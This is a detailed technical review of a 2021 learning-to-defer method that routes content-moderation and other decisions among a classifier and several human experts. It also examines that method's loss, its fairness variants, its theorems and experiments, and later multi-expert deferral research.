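# Vijay Keswani on deferral to multiple human experts in hybrid decision systems

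## Why an AI system would choose among several human experts

Learning to defer is a way of building machine-learning systems that handle some cases themselves and pass the others to a person. Engineers train the system to make that split according to how accurate the person is likely to be. Early methods mostly assumed that only one person was available. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021), Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi proposed a method for the more common situation where several people are available, each with their own strengths and biases.

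A company might use a model to find offensive posts on a social network. The model can label most posts unaided, but a post written in African-American English (AAE) may contain a word that an outsider would mistake for an insult. Some of the company's moderators read the dialect well and others misread it, so the system has to decide both whether to ask a person and whom to ask. These decisions depend on each other because asking is only worthwhile if the person who answers is better at judging that post than the model.

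The *classifier* is the model that assigns the label ("offensive" or "not offensive"). An *expert* is a person the system can consult. Keswani and colleagues use the word for both crowd workers and specialists. They also count the classifier as an expert, so the system can choose to rely on it without consulting a person. A second model, the *deferrer*, gives each expert a weight for each case. *Ground truth* means the labels that researchers treat as correct in training and testing. A *protected group* is a group defined by an attribute such as race, gender or dialect. A system is unfair, in the sense used here, if it is markedly less accurate for some of these groups than for others.

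Moderators can differ widely in accuracy. Keswani and colleagues paid 170 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 1,471 Twitter posts, about half of them in AAE according to an automatic dialect model. Around ten people judged each post. Workers agreed with the ground truth 77% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from about 38% to 98%. Of the 170 workers, 92 did better on non-AAE posts, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and 75 did better on AAE posts, by an average of 7.1 points.

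The workers' overall accuracy varies far too much to be explained by chance, which is good evidence that it matters whom the system asks. There is only weak evidence that the right person to ask changes with the dialect. Each worker labelled 50 to 100 posts, so perhaps 25 to 50 per dialect, and on samples that small a worker who is equally good at both dialects would still show a gap of roughly seven to ten points by chance.

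### The authors and their papers

Keswani did the 2021 work at Amazon, where his CV lists research internships in 2020 and 2021, during a doctorate at Yale under L. Elisa Celis. Matthew Lease, of the University of Texas at Austin, and Krishnaram Kenthapadi were also at Amazon. The paper appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It assumes that somebody has the correct answers for the training cases. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) dropped that assumption. Celis joined the three for *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation* (Keswani, Celis and colleagues, 2023), which addressed the same problem in assigning tasks to people and appeared at HHAI, a conference on hybrid human-AI systems.

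According to his own page, Keswani was a postdoctoral associate at Duke University as of March 2026 and also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon. Deferral to several experts has become its own line of research, with work as recent as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

### What earlier methods left out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier is right 70% of the time on posts like the one above. Moderator A is right on 90% of AAE posts and 60% of other posts, and moderator B's rates are the reverse. If the two kinds of post are equally common, each moderator is right 75% of the time overall.

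The oldest approach, rejection learning, lets a classifier abstain at a fixed price. Write $s=1$ if the classifier abstains on a case and $s=0$ if it labels the case. Training then minimises the sum, over all cases, of

$$(1-s)\,\ell(y,\hat{y}_M) + s\,c$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's output $\hat{y}_M$ is from the true label $y$, and $c$ is a constant. If $\ell$ simply counts errors, the best policy is to label a case only when the chance of error is below $c$. With $c = 0.2$, a classifier that is 70% sure abstains. It abstains even if B is the only moderator on duty, and B is right about AAE posts less often than the classifier is.

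Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave learning to defer its name by replacing the constant with the loss of the person who will actually decide:

$$(1-s)\,\ell(y,\hat{y}_M) + s\,\ell(y,\hat{y}_D)$$

Here $\hat{y}_D$ is the decision-maker's answer. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every input, which is rarely true of real people. Their example is a skin-cancer model that performs badly on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the uncertain model. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions disadvantage some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

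Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the theory for a classifier and a "rejector" that picks between classifier and expert. If all errors cost the same, the ideal rule is to defer whenever

$$\max_{y} P(Y=y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M=Y \mid x)$$

that is, whenever the expert's answer $M$ is at least as likely to be right, given the visible features $x$, as the classifier's best guess. This suggests an easy recipe: train the classifier alone, train another model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag showed how the recipe can fail. Imagine two groups of cases, one of which the expert handles perfectly, and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. Trained alone, the classifier tries to fit both groups and may fit neither. Trained together with the rejector, it can ignore the expert's group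 and get the other one right. In 200 simulated problems of this general kind, their joint method beat the recipe by 6.4 percentage points of accuracy on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

The advantage nearly disappeared on about 25,000 tweets with a simulated expert who was worse at AAE, where the two methods scored 92.9% and 92.4%. The fairness result from that dataset is more worrying. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged AAE tweets than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both dialects, but combining the two with the simpler method produced a gap of 0.449. Adding an almost unbiased expert roughly doubled the bias because the bias depends on which cases go to whom. Their own method did not reduce the gap significantly either.

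Both of these papers assume one fixed expert. Madras and colleagues suggested that a system could train on decisions pooled from many people, since people tend to share habits. But pooling moderators A and B treats them as a single person who is right 75% of the time on either dialect. The system defers because 75% is higher than its own 70%, and the post then goes to A or B at random. Sending the AAE post to A would have given a 90% chance of a correct decision.

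Crowdsourcing research has produced methods for assigning tasks among many workers. These methods usually lack a classifier, whereas Keswani and colleagues want a classifier to do most of the work, with people helping where it is weak. One can train a classifier first and add it as another worker, but this brings back the straight-line problem, since a classifier trained alone uses some of its capacity on cases that a person will take anyway. Some allocation methods are also too coarse. The "LL" algorithm, one of two that Keswani and colleagues used for comparison, gives each worker a single reliability score, which would be the same for A and B.

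### Two studies of people working beside a model

Keswani and colleagues motivate their method with one finding in favour of human reviewers and one against. The favourable finding, from child protection, is that reviewers frequently flagged wrong risk scores. They credit it to Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, but it comes from a different paper. The 2018 study describes the tool itself, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. The tool shows hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. A score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor overrode it. Supervisors overrode nearly one in four, at rates that varied from one supervisor to the next. The researchers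 found these overrides difficult to explain, and their results don't show that the supervisors were right.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives evidence that staff caught the tool's errors. A technical glitch had fed the tool some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw an incorrect score. This let the researchers compare calls with similar displayed scores but different correct scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They also seem to have picked the right ones, since after investigation the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

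Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked only because of the glitch. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates, except in the highest band of scores. Staff also differed from one another. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior hotline workers were far more likely to send a referral for investigation.

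The unfavourable finding comes from Green and Chen's bail experiment in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited 554 people on Mechanical Turk, showed each person profiles of 25 real defendants from a pool of 500, and asked them to estimate the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. One group saw only the profiles, while the other also saw scores from a model that used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, people who saw the scores averaged 0.786, which was better than people who didn't (0.756) but worse than the model alone (0.807).

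Participants also went above the model's score more often for Black defendants (30.0% of estimates) than for white ones (22.0%). The average effect was small, with estimates 2.4 percentage points above the model's for Black defendants and 0.2 below for white ones. Race was not statistically significant once Green and Chen accounted for other features. Participants seem to have reacted to things like prior arrests, which the model had already counted and which are more common in the records of Black defendants. Race did matter directly in a separate analysis of cases where the model's score was higher than what unaided people guessed. In those cases, participants who saw the score gave estimates that were 68% of the way from the unaided guess to the score for Black defendants and 54% for white ones. The participants were laypeople, not judges, so the results are weak evidence about courtrooms,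 but they make it hard to assume that a human check removes bias.

### What experts see and the model doesn't

The hotline staff and the bail participants differed in many ways, including their experience and the information they had. Hotline staff heard the allegation, which the tool did not use, and could look up the correct records when the glitch corrupted the tool's inputs. The bail participants saw the model's five inputs plus race and gender, so they had little of value to add.

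That difference corresponds to the central assumption of Keswani's method. Each case has features $X$, which are available to the classifier, the deferrer and the experts, and additional information $W$, which only the experts have. $W$ may be a fact about the case or an expert's training and background. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one usually can't build an accurate imitation of an expert, because part of what drives the expert's answers is missing from the data. If one could, there would be no need to keep asking the expert. But a model can learn from $X$ where each expert tends to be right. To train it, one marks moderator A's past answers as right or wrong against the ground truth and looks for a pattern in $X$. A model that can't tell whether an AAE post is offensive may still detect that the post is in AAE and learn that A is usually right about such posts.

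This works only to the extent that an expert's strengths correlate with something in $X$. Dialect meets this condition because it shows in the text. The hotline is a harder case because a deferrer might learn from administrative records that staff outperform the tool on families with little history on file, but it could not learn from those records that today's caller has described an emergency.

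The assumption also matters less in the moderation experiments than in child protection. The Mechanical Turk workers saw the same posts as the classifier, along with the predicted dialect, so their $W$ was mostly their own ability to read the posts. This advantage can shrink as classifiers improve, but in child protection even a better classifier would not have access to the phone call. In either setting, the deferrer has to learn the strengths of all the experts at once. Keswani and colleagues, restating the assumption in 2022, chose to train a single deferrer that divides the cases among the experts rather than build a separate model to predict each person's errors.

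## Training the classifier and the deferrer together

Keswani and colleagues combine the experts' answers in a weighted vote. Take a label with two values, 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". Each human expert votes 1 or 0, and the classifier, which counts as one more expert, outputs a probability between 0 and 1. The deferrer takes the features of the case and outputs a weight $D_i$ between 0 and 1 for each expert. If $E_i$ is the vote of expert $i$, the system computes

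$$x = \sum_i D_i E_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{e^x}{e^x + e^{1-x}}$$

and treats $\hat{y}$ as the probability that the correct label is 1. This probability is above one half exactly when $x$ is, so the system answers 1 if $x > 0.5$.

Suppose moderator A, who reads AAE well, votes 1 (offensive) on an AAE post, moderator B votes 0, and the classifier outputs 0.4. The deferrer's weights are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for the classifier. Then $x = 0.6 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.64$ and the probability that the post is offensive is about 0.57, so the system labels it offensive, almost entirely because of A's vote.

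Training adjusts both models to lower one loss, averaged over the training cases:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{clf}} - \alpha_2\left[\,y\log\hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $L_{\text{clf}}$ measures the classifier's own error, and the term with $\alpha_2$ measures the error of the combined decision. Because the classifier's output is one of the votes in the combined decision, training can improve the classifier even if $\alpha_1 = 0$.

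### How the weights change

Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the combined term, the step is proportional to $(1-\hat{y})\,E_i$ if the truth is 1 and to $-\hat{y}\,E_i$ if the truth is 0. With a learning rate of 0.05 and $\alpha_2 = 1$, one step changes the weights in the example as follows:

| Expert | Vote | Weight before | After, if truth is 1 | After, if truth is 0 |
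|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator A | 1 | 0.600 | 0.643 | 0.543 |
| Moderator B | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Classifier | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.077 |

(In practice the deferrer is a function of the features, so the step changes its parameters, and the weights on similar posts shift as well.)

B's weight stays the same in both columns. A person's weight changes only after a vote of 1, rising if the vote was correct and falling if it was wrong. Keswani and colleagues summarise this as rewarding the more accurate experts, which is true in relative terms because B gains on A if the truth is 0. But a vote of 0 adds nothing to $x$, so a weight measures how far to trust that expert's votes of 1. The paper's theorem about the updates also assumes votes of exactly 0 or 1, whereas the classifier's vote is 0.4. Although this leans towards 0, the classifier's weight rises when the truth is 1 and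 falls when the truth is 0.

The weights need not sum to one, so a minority can win even when all experts have equal weight. If three experts each have a weight of 0.6, and one votes 1 while the other two vote 0, then $x$ is 0.6 and the system answers 1. The formula treats $1-x$ as the support for label 0, which is correct only if the weights sum to one. Here it gives 0.4, although the two votes for 0 have a total weight of 1.2.

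The version for more than two labels doesn't have this problem, because it adds up the support for each label separately. On the same three votes, it would compare 1.2 with 0.6 and output 0. It also raises the weight of anyone who votes correctly, whichever label they chose. Forcing the weights to sum to one would fix the two-label version.

### Head start, costs, dropout and committees

A classifier with a small weight learns slowly from the combined term, because its share of the gradient is proportional to its weight. At the start of training the classifier's outputs are close to random, so the deferrer learns to give it little weight, which can then keep it from improving. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest giving the classifier a head start by setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 1 - t^{-c}$ at training step $t$. In their simulations of content moderation $c$ was 0.5, so $\alpha_2$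 was 0 at the first step, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.9 at the hundredth and last.

A head start that is too long brings back the weakness of a classifier trained alone. As an alternative, they mention switching on the combined term only for cases the classifier gets wrong. The deferrer would then never train on a case where relying on the classifier was right, which seems like a serious drawback.

Consulting people costs money and the classifier is nearly free, so one can add a penalty to the loss that multiplies each human expert's weight by the price of consulting that person and by a constant $\lambda$. In a simulation with 20 moderators, a price of 1 each and $\lambda = 0.05$, the classifier received about 5% of the total weight. This is roughly an equal share among the moderators and the classifier, whereas Keswani and colleagues say they want the classifier to handle most of the workload.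 A larger $\lambda$ would shift weight to the classifier, but in their tests larger values made the results either more variable or closer to those of the classifier alone.

Dropout is meant to keep the deferrer from sending everything to the best moderator. For each training case, the procedure ignores each expert's vote with some probability (0.2 in the simulations) and does not train that expert's weight on the case. The evidence that this spreads the work is thin. It consists of a plot from a single run, in which the weights rise with the experts' accuracies without being concentrated on a few people. The method does not cap anyone's caseload once the system is in use, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a small group could still get too much work.

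So far, every expert with a non-zero weight has to vote on every case, which would be very expensive with 20 moderators. The sparse version draws a committee of $k$ experts for each case, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and replaces the weighted sum with the committee's average vote times the total weight. The draws are independent, so the same expert can be drawn more than once.

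In the example above with $k = 1$, the system draws A 60% of the time and answers 1. The rest of the time it draws B or the classifier and answers 0, whereas the full vote would have answered 1 every time.

Keswani and colleagues prove a bound on how much a committee changes the logarithm of the predicted probability on average. For a one-member committee in this example, the average change is about 0.40 and the bound is 2.43. The bound never falls below 1 and doesn't depend on the committee size $k$, so it doesn't help in choosing one. They infer from the bound that committees do little harm when the weights produce low dispersion. This doesn't follow, because the part of the bound that stays above 1 doesn't depend on dispersion. With the real Mechanical Turk workers, committees did as well as the classifier alone only when they had around 60 or more members.

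### A test with three clusters

To check that the deferrer can divide up the cases, Keswani and colleagues generated 1,000 points with two features each and trained on 800 of them. The points form three clusters of about equal size. The orange cluster has two well-separated halves, labelled 1 and 0, so a straight line can classify it. In the blue and green clusters the labels are coin flips, so no classifier can do better than chance. One simulated expert is always right on blue and another is always right on green, and each guesses elsewhere. The ideal system classifies orange itself and sends blue and green to the matching experts.

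| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone (a support vector machine) | about 0.67 |
| LL | 0.67 |
| CrowdSelect | about 0.83 |
| Joint framework, one expert per case | 0.91 |
| Joint framework, full weighted vote | 1.00 |

The crowdsourcing method LL could not do well here because it rates each worker with a single number and then sends every case to the same people. Each expert is always right on one cluster and right half the time on the other two, so both are about 67% accurate overall. CrowdSelect, the other crowdsourcing method, chooses workers case by case. It needs an estimate of how likely each worker is to be right, so Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each worker to provide one. The sparse joint version lost accuracy because the deferrer gave some weight to the blue expert on a few orange points, where that expert guesses. Keswani and colleagues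 suggest that consultation costs would prevent this.

The clusters recreate the straight-line problem that Mozannar and Sontag described. They lie along a diagonal, with the two orange halves at positions 0 and 3, blue at 6 and green at 9. The joint framework here uses a logistic classifier, which has to fit all the clusters if it trains alone. The coin-flip labels in blue and green then flatten its slope and move its boundary to about 5.5, beyond both orange halves, so it gives both halves the same label and gets one of them wrong. In joint training, the experts handle blue and green, so the classifier can put its boundary between the orange halves.

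The reported results don't isolate this effect, though. Keswani and colleagues say the support vector machine was accurate on orange even though it was trained alone. A perfect deferrer added to it afterwards would therefore also have scored 1.00. CrowdSelect had two disadvantages, a classifier trained in advance and separate models of each worker's errors, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Training the same deferrer with a fixed logistic classifier would have provided a better comparison.

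### Does training always find the best solution?

Keswani and colleagues say that it does, under some conditions. Their convergence theorem says that gradient descent gets within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss, in a number of steps proportional to

$$\frac{(\ell + m)(\delta^2 + m)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is the number of experts including the classifier, $\ell$ limits how sharply the gradient of the classifier's loss can change, and $\delta$ limits how far the classifier starts from its best setting.

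The proof relies on a standard result for convex functions. A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the models, the setting halfway between them has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. The result requires the loss to be convex when both models change at once. The paper's appendix shows only that it is convex in each model while the other stays fixed. This is weaker, because the loss depends on the classifier's output multiplied by the weight the deferrer gives it.

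The loss isn't jointly convex. In a small counterexample, the classifier is the only expert, the true label is 1, and $\alpha_1 = 0$, as in the three-cluster test.

| Classifier's weight | Classifier's output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 |

The loss at the midpoint is higher than 0.813, the average of the top and bottom rows, so the proof of the theorem fails at least for this setting. If the weight and output are both exactly 0, neither has a gradient, and training stays at the worst loss in the table. A small push away from zero is enough to escape, so I don't expect this point to cause much trouble in practice.

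Even if the theorem held, it would barely apply to the content moderation simulations. Those used two-layer neural networks, whose losses generally aren't convex in their parameters. They also used a coefficient $\alpha_2$ that changes over time, whereas the theorem assumes constant coefficients. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

### Later losses for several experts

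Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of wrong decisions, because that number changes in jumps. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it perfectly also yields the best deferral rule. When exactly one party decides each case, the best rule is to give the case to the party most likely to be right, which extends Mozannar and Sontag's rule to several experts.

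Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, proposed the first consistent surrogates for several experts. One of them gives a score to every label and every expert, converts all the scores into shares $p$ that sum to one, and minimises

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \sum_{j \text{ correct}} \log p_{\perp_j}$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the true label and $p_{\perp_j}$ the share of expert $j$. This raises the share of the true label and of every expert who got the case right. Their other surrogate, called one-vs-all, trains each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction. It gave better estimates of how often each expert is right: in one simulation its average error was about 2 percentage points, against about 4.5 for the shared version.

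Verma and colleagues also proved that an earlier loss for several experts, introduced by Hemmer and colleagues in 2022, is inconsistent. They say only that the 2021 method belongs to the same broad family (mixtures of experts) and addresses a different problem, since it can pass a case to any set of experts. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The best rule for choosing one decider gets 80%, so it's the wrong standard for a system that takes votes. As far as these papers go, nobody has shown whether the 2021 loss is consistent.

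Keswani and colleagues listed small committees of variable size as future work. Verma and colleagues later developed a procedure that varies the number of experts by case, picking a set that contains the best expert with a specified probability. They tested it on images with ten simulated experts. When only one or two of the ten knew the answer, the variable sets reached around 90% accuracy, while a fixed committee of five stayed below 80%.

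Consistency in this sense assumes models flexible enough to represent any rule. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extended the shared loss of Verma and colleagues to a broad family, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that none of these losses has a useful guarantee for simpler models. Even if some linear classifier and linear deferrer together make no errors, as is roughly true of the three clusters, minimising the earlier losses over linear models may fail to find that pair. Mao and colleagues constructed a loss that provably finds it. On simulated data of this kind, their loss came close to 100% accuracy and the earlier ones did not. On ordinary image datasets the differences were small, for example 92.2% against 91.9% and 92.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*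 (2026) calls their work the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer, to its authors' knowledge. Mao and colleagues cite the 2021 paper but don't analyse its loss.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make the classifier worse, even when the loss is consistent. The shared loss has one term for the true label and one for each correct expert, and all of them draw on the same total. The best share for a label is therefore its true probability divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With ten experts who are each 80% accurate, label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 shrink to shares of 0.078 and 0.033. The order is still right, but the gap is so small that a model trained on limited data easily gets the order wrong.

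In experiments by Liu and colleagues on ImageNet photographs with simulated specialists in dog breeds, going from 4 to 20 experts raised the system's error from 42.7% to 48.0% with the shared loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all. Error also rose with real annotators on the MiceBone dataset, from 15.2% with two annotators to 16.7% with eight, using the shared loss. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding only the correct expert with the highest current score in each case, which kept the ImageNet error near 42% at every pool size.

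It isn't clear whether the 2021 method has this problem, and Liu and colleagues don't discuss that method. The cause they identify is absent, because the method's loss has a single term for the combined decision and doesn't divide one total among labels and experts. Accuracy rose when Keswani and colleagues increased the number of simulated moderators from 10 to 35. But they measured the accuracy of the final decisions, which more voters with independent errors would improve even if the classifier were getting worse.

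Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object to the remedy of rewarding one expert. Whenever two experts are both right, training lowers the score of the one who wasn't chosen, so an expert who scores higher early in training can stay ahead permanently. In a simulation with a rare specialist, a system trained this way never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right. They propose separating the scores completely. One part of the model estimates the label probabilities, another estimates each expert's chance of being right, and the system compares the highest number from each.

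With 32 redundant simulated experts on CIFAR-10, this reached 91.9% accuracy, against 90.8% for a classifier alone and 85.9% for the remedy of Liu and colleagues. It also had the highest accuracy with real annotators at every pool size tested. But on Covertype, a dataset about forest types, the system scored 93.4% while its own classifier scored 94.1%, so deferring made the decisions slightly worse.

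Montreuil and colleagues don't mention the 2021 loss either, but their proposal conflicts with its main idea. Once the scores are separate, the experts' answers no longer affect the classifier's part of the loss. This is close to the simple recipe that Mozannar and Sontag criticised, except that the two parts can share a neural network's internal features. With separate linear models on the three clusters, the classifier would again put its boundary at about 5.5 and mislabel half of orange. Joint training helps most when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. A large network has less need to specialise, and interference between labels and experts may well be the bigger problem for it.

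## Making the decisions fair across groups

The joint loss is an average over all training cases, so training can lower it by making decisions more accurate for a large group and less accurate for a small one. About 36% of the posts in the main Twitter dataset are in AAE. If moderator B's votes help on the other 64%, giving B more weight everywhere may lower the average loss even though B misreads AAE. Keswani and colleagues therefore propose two variants of the method that minimise a different quantity from the overall average.

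### Two fairness objectives

Write $L^z$ for the joint loss averaged over the cases of group $z$ alone, $F$ for the classifier and $D$ for the deferrer. The *balanced* variant minimises the sum of the group losses, so every group counts equally, however small it is. The *minimax* variant minimises the loss of whichever group is worst served:

$$\text{balanced: } \min_{F,D} \sum_z L^z(F,D) \qquad\quad \text{minimax: } \min_{F,D}\, \max_z L^z(F,D)$$

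With invented losses for three candidate systems, and 64% of posts outside AAE, each objective selects a different system (in bold):

| System | Non-AAE loss | AAE loss | Average over all posts | Sum of the two losses | Larger of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.308** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.322 | **0.66** | 0.36 |
| R | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.70 | **0.35** |

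Minimax prefers R to Q, although R costs non-AAE posts 0.05 and gains AAE posts only 0.01.

Training requires a group label for each case, but the finished system doesn't. This is useful where privacy rules or missing records keep the group unknown, or where the law forbids using it as an input, as can happen in credit and insurance. The method still depends on the deferrer responding to dialect, which it can detect from the text.

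Keswani and colleagues trained the minimax variant with an algorithm from *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020). The algorithm starts by weighting each group by its share of the data. In each round, it finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, then multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with that group's loss. The final system picks at random among the models from all the rounds.

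Diana and colleagues prefer minimax to the more common goal of equal error rates because a system can equalise error rates by making more errors on the easier group, which helps nobody. Under minimax, no group has a higher error rate than the rate all groups would share if errors were equalised. Their example is predicting harm to children, where most of the people affected are disadvantaged and there is no privileged group to take from.

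### Does minimax training narrow the gap?

Keswani and colleagues state a theorem that, for two groups, the gap between the groups' losses is no larger at the best minimax solution than at the best ordinary solution.

Let group 0 be the group with the higher loss under minimax training, and group 1 the other. Suppose group 0 also has the higher loss under ordinary training. Minimax training can't raise group 0's loss. It can't lower group 1's loss either, because the minimax solution would then have a lower average loss than the solution that minimises the average. So the gap narrows or stays the same, and this part of the proof is sound.

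The proof can fail when ordinary training serves group 1 worse and minimax serves group 0 worse, because one step then requires group 0 to be at most half of the data. Suppose group 0 is 90% of the data and only two systems are possible, with losses of (1, 2) and (1.9, 0) for groups 0 and 1. Ordinary training selects the first system, since its average loss is 1.1 against 1.71. Minimax selects the second, since its larger loss is 1.9 against 2, and the gap between the groups' losses widens from 1 to 1.9.

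This can happen only because the joint loss isn't convex in both models at once. If it were, a blend of the two systems would beat both of them on the worst-off group. Random mixing has the same effect as convexity. Using the (1.9, 0) system on a random 34% of cases and the (1, 2) system on the rest gives both groups an expected loss of about 1.31. So the theorem holds for the kind of random mixture that the algorithm of Diana and colleagues returns, provided it finds the best model in every round. Diana and colleagues can guarantee this for convex problems but not for neural networks, which Keswani and colleagues used. With mixing, two identical posts may also get different answers.

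The theorem is also about loss rather than errors. Suppose a system gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every post in one group. It makes no errors there, but its loss is 0.67. In another group, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on four fifths of posts and 0.1 on the rest. It gets 20% of the posts in that group wrong, yet its loss is lower, at 0.54.

The voting formula makes this mismatch worse for moderation. Weights and votes are never negative, so the formula can't give "not offensive" a probability above 0.73, and the loss on a harmless post is at least 0.31. A group in which half the posts are harmless therefore has an average loss of at least 0.16 even if the system labels every post correctly, while a group with only offensive posts can have a loss close to 0. Minimax training may then focus most on reducing the loss for the group with more harmless posts,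 whether or not the system makes more mistakes on it.

### Twenty simulated moderators

The larger of the two moderation tests used about 25,000 Twitter posts that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. According to Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Davidson's team searched for terms from an online database of hate speech and collected labels from at least three crowd workers per post. Those labels class 83% of the posts as hate speech or otherwise offensive, so a system that flagged everything would match them 83% of the time. An automatic model labelled each post's dialect.

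Keswani and colleagues simulated 20 moderators, 15 of them biased against AAE. Each of the 15 had a random accuracy between 60% and 100% on non-AAE posts, and a lower one, still above 60%, on AAE posts. That averages out at 80% and 70%. The other five had the opposite bias. Accuracies were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Method | Non-AAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.96 (0.00) |
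| CrowdSelect | 0.89 (0.06) | 0.93 (0.04) |
| LL | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.95 (0.04) |
| Joint framework | 0.89 (0.03) | 0.97 (0.00) |
| Balanced variant | 0.92 (0.02) | 0.98 (0.00) |
| Minimax variant | 0.98 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.01) |
| Minimax variant, committees of five | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.98 (0.00) |

Minimax nearly closed the gap, and it did so by improving the worse-served group, not by harming the other. (A later passage in the paper puts the classifier at 84% on AAE posts and 91% on the rest. That contradicts the table and would make AAE the worse-served group.)

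The fairness objectives probably don't account for all of the improvement. The balanced variant gives non-AAE posts, which make up 64% of the data, less weight than ordinary training does, yet accuracy on them rose from 0.89 to 0.92. Minimax also raised overall accuracy, from 0.92 to 0.98. Ordinary training is meant to minimise average loss, so if it had succeeded, another objective would be unlikely to do so much better on average. It ran for only 100 steps and probably stopped well short of the optimum. If so, part of the minimax gain may come from better optimisation.

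The simulated moderators also make the task easy for any method that pools votes. If they err independently, as the design implies, a plain majority of all 20 would be right on about 98% of AAE posts and more than 99% of the others, with no training at all. (Random committees of five scored 0.83 on non-AAE posts, where a majority of five should average about 0.92, so the researchers may have combined the votes in some other way.)

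LL did almost as well as minimax, and the differences are within its standard errors. The main argument against LL is workload, because it sends every post to the same few people. Keswani and colleagues spread the work more widely but didn't reduce it much. They point out that since the classifier held about 5% of the weight, a committee of five would consult it on around 25% of posts. But a post avoids human review only if all five draws select the classifier, which can happen on at most 5% of posts when its average weight is 5%. At least 95% of posts therefore still went to a person, although the classifier was supposed to do most of the work.

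### The test with real workers

The Mechanical Turk study replaced the simulated moderators with the 170 human workers. They saw the predicted dialect of each post and chose among five descriptions: three kinds of threat or insult, profanity, or none of these. Everything except "none of these" counted as offensive. Agreement among the workers was 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Keswani and colleagues wanted workers who differed, though agreement this low would be poor for a dataset meant to provide correct labels.

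They selected the 1,471 posts so that hate speech, offensive posts and harmless posts were equally common in both dialects. This makes accuracy a fairer comparison than in the larger dataset. They then trained on four fifths of the posts and tested on the rest, five times over:

| Method | Overall | Non-AAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.04) |
| Joint framework | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.83 (0.03) |
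| Balanced variant | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.87 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.04) |
| Minimax variant | 0.85 (0.02) | 0.87 (0.02) | 0.83 (0.02) |

Deferral raised average accuracy by 11 points for non-AAE posts and by 3 points for AAE posts, though the 3-point gain is within the standard errors. The gap between the groups stayed at four points but reversed, so that accuracy was now lower for AAE posts. Neither fair variant narrowed the gap, and under the balanced variant it was six points. If the two groups' errors are treated as independent, the gap for the joint framework has a standard error of about five points, so the study can't show that any of these systems was unfair, or that one was fairer than another. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the fair variants made no significant difference here, but they still conclude that the framework increased fairness, which the table doesn't support.

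It is also unclear whether the deferrer improved on the workers' own votes. The majority vote of everyone who labelled a post was right about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the joint framework. The difference is small, but the majority vote needs no training or classifier.

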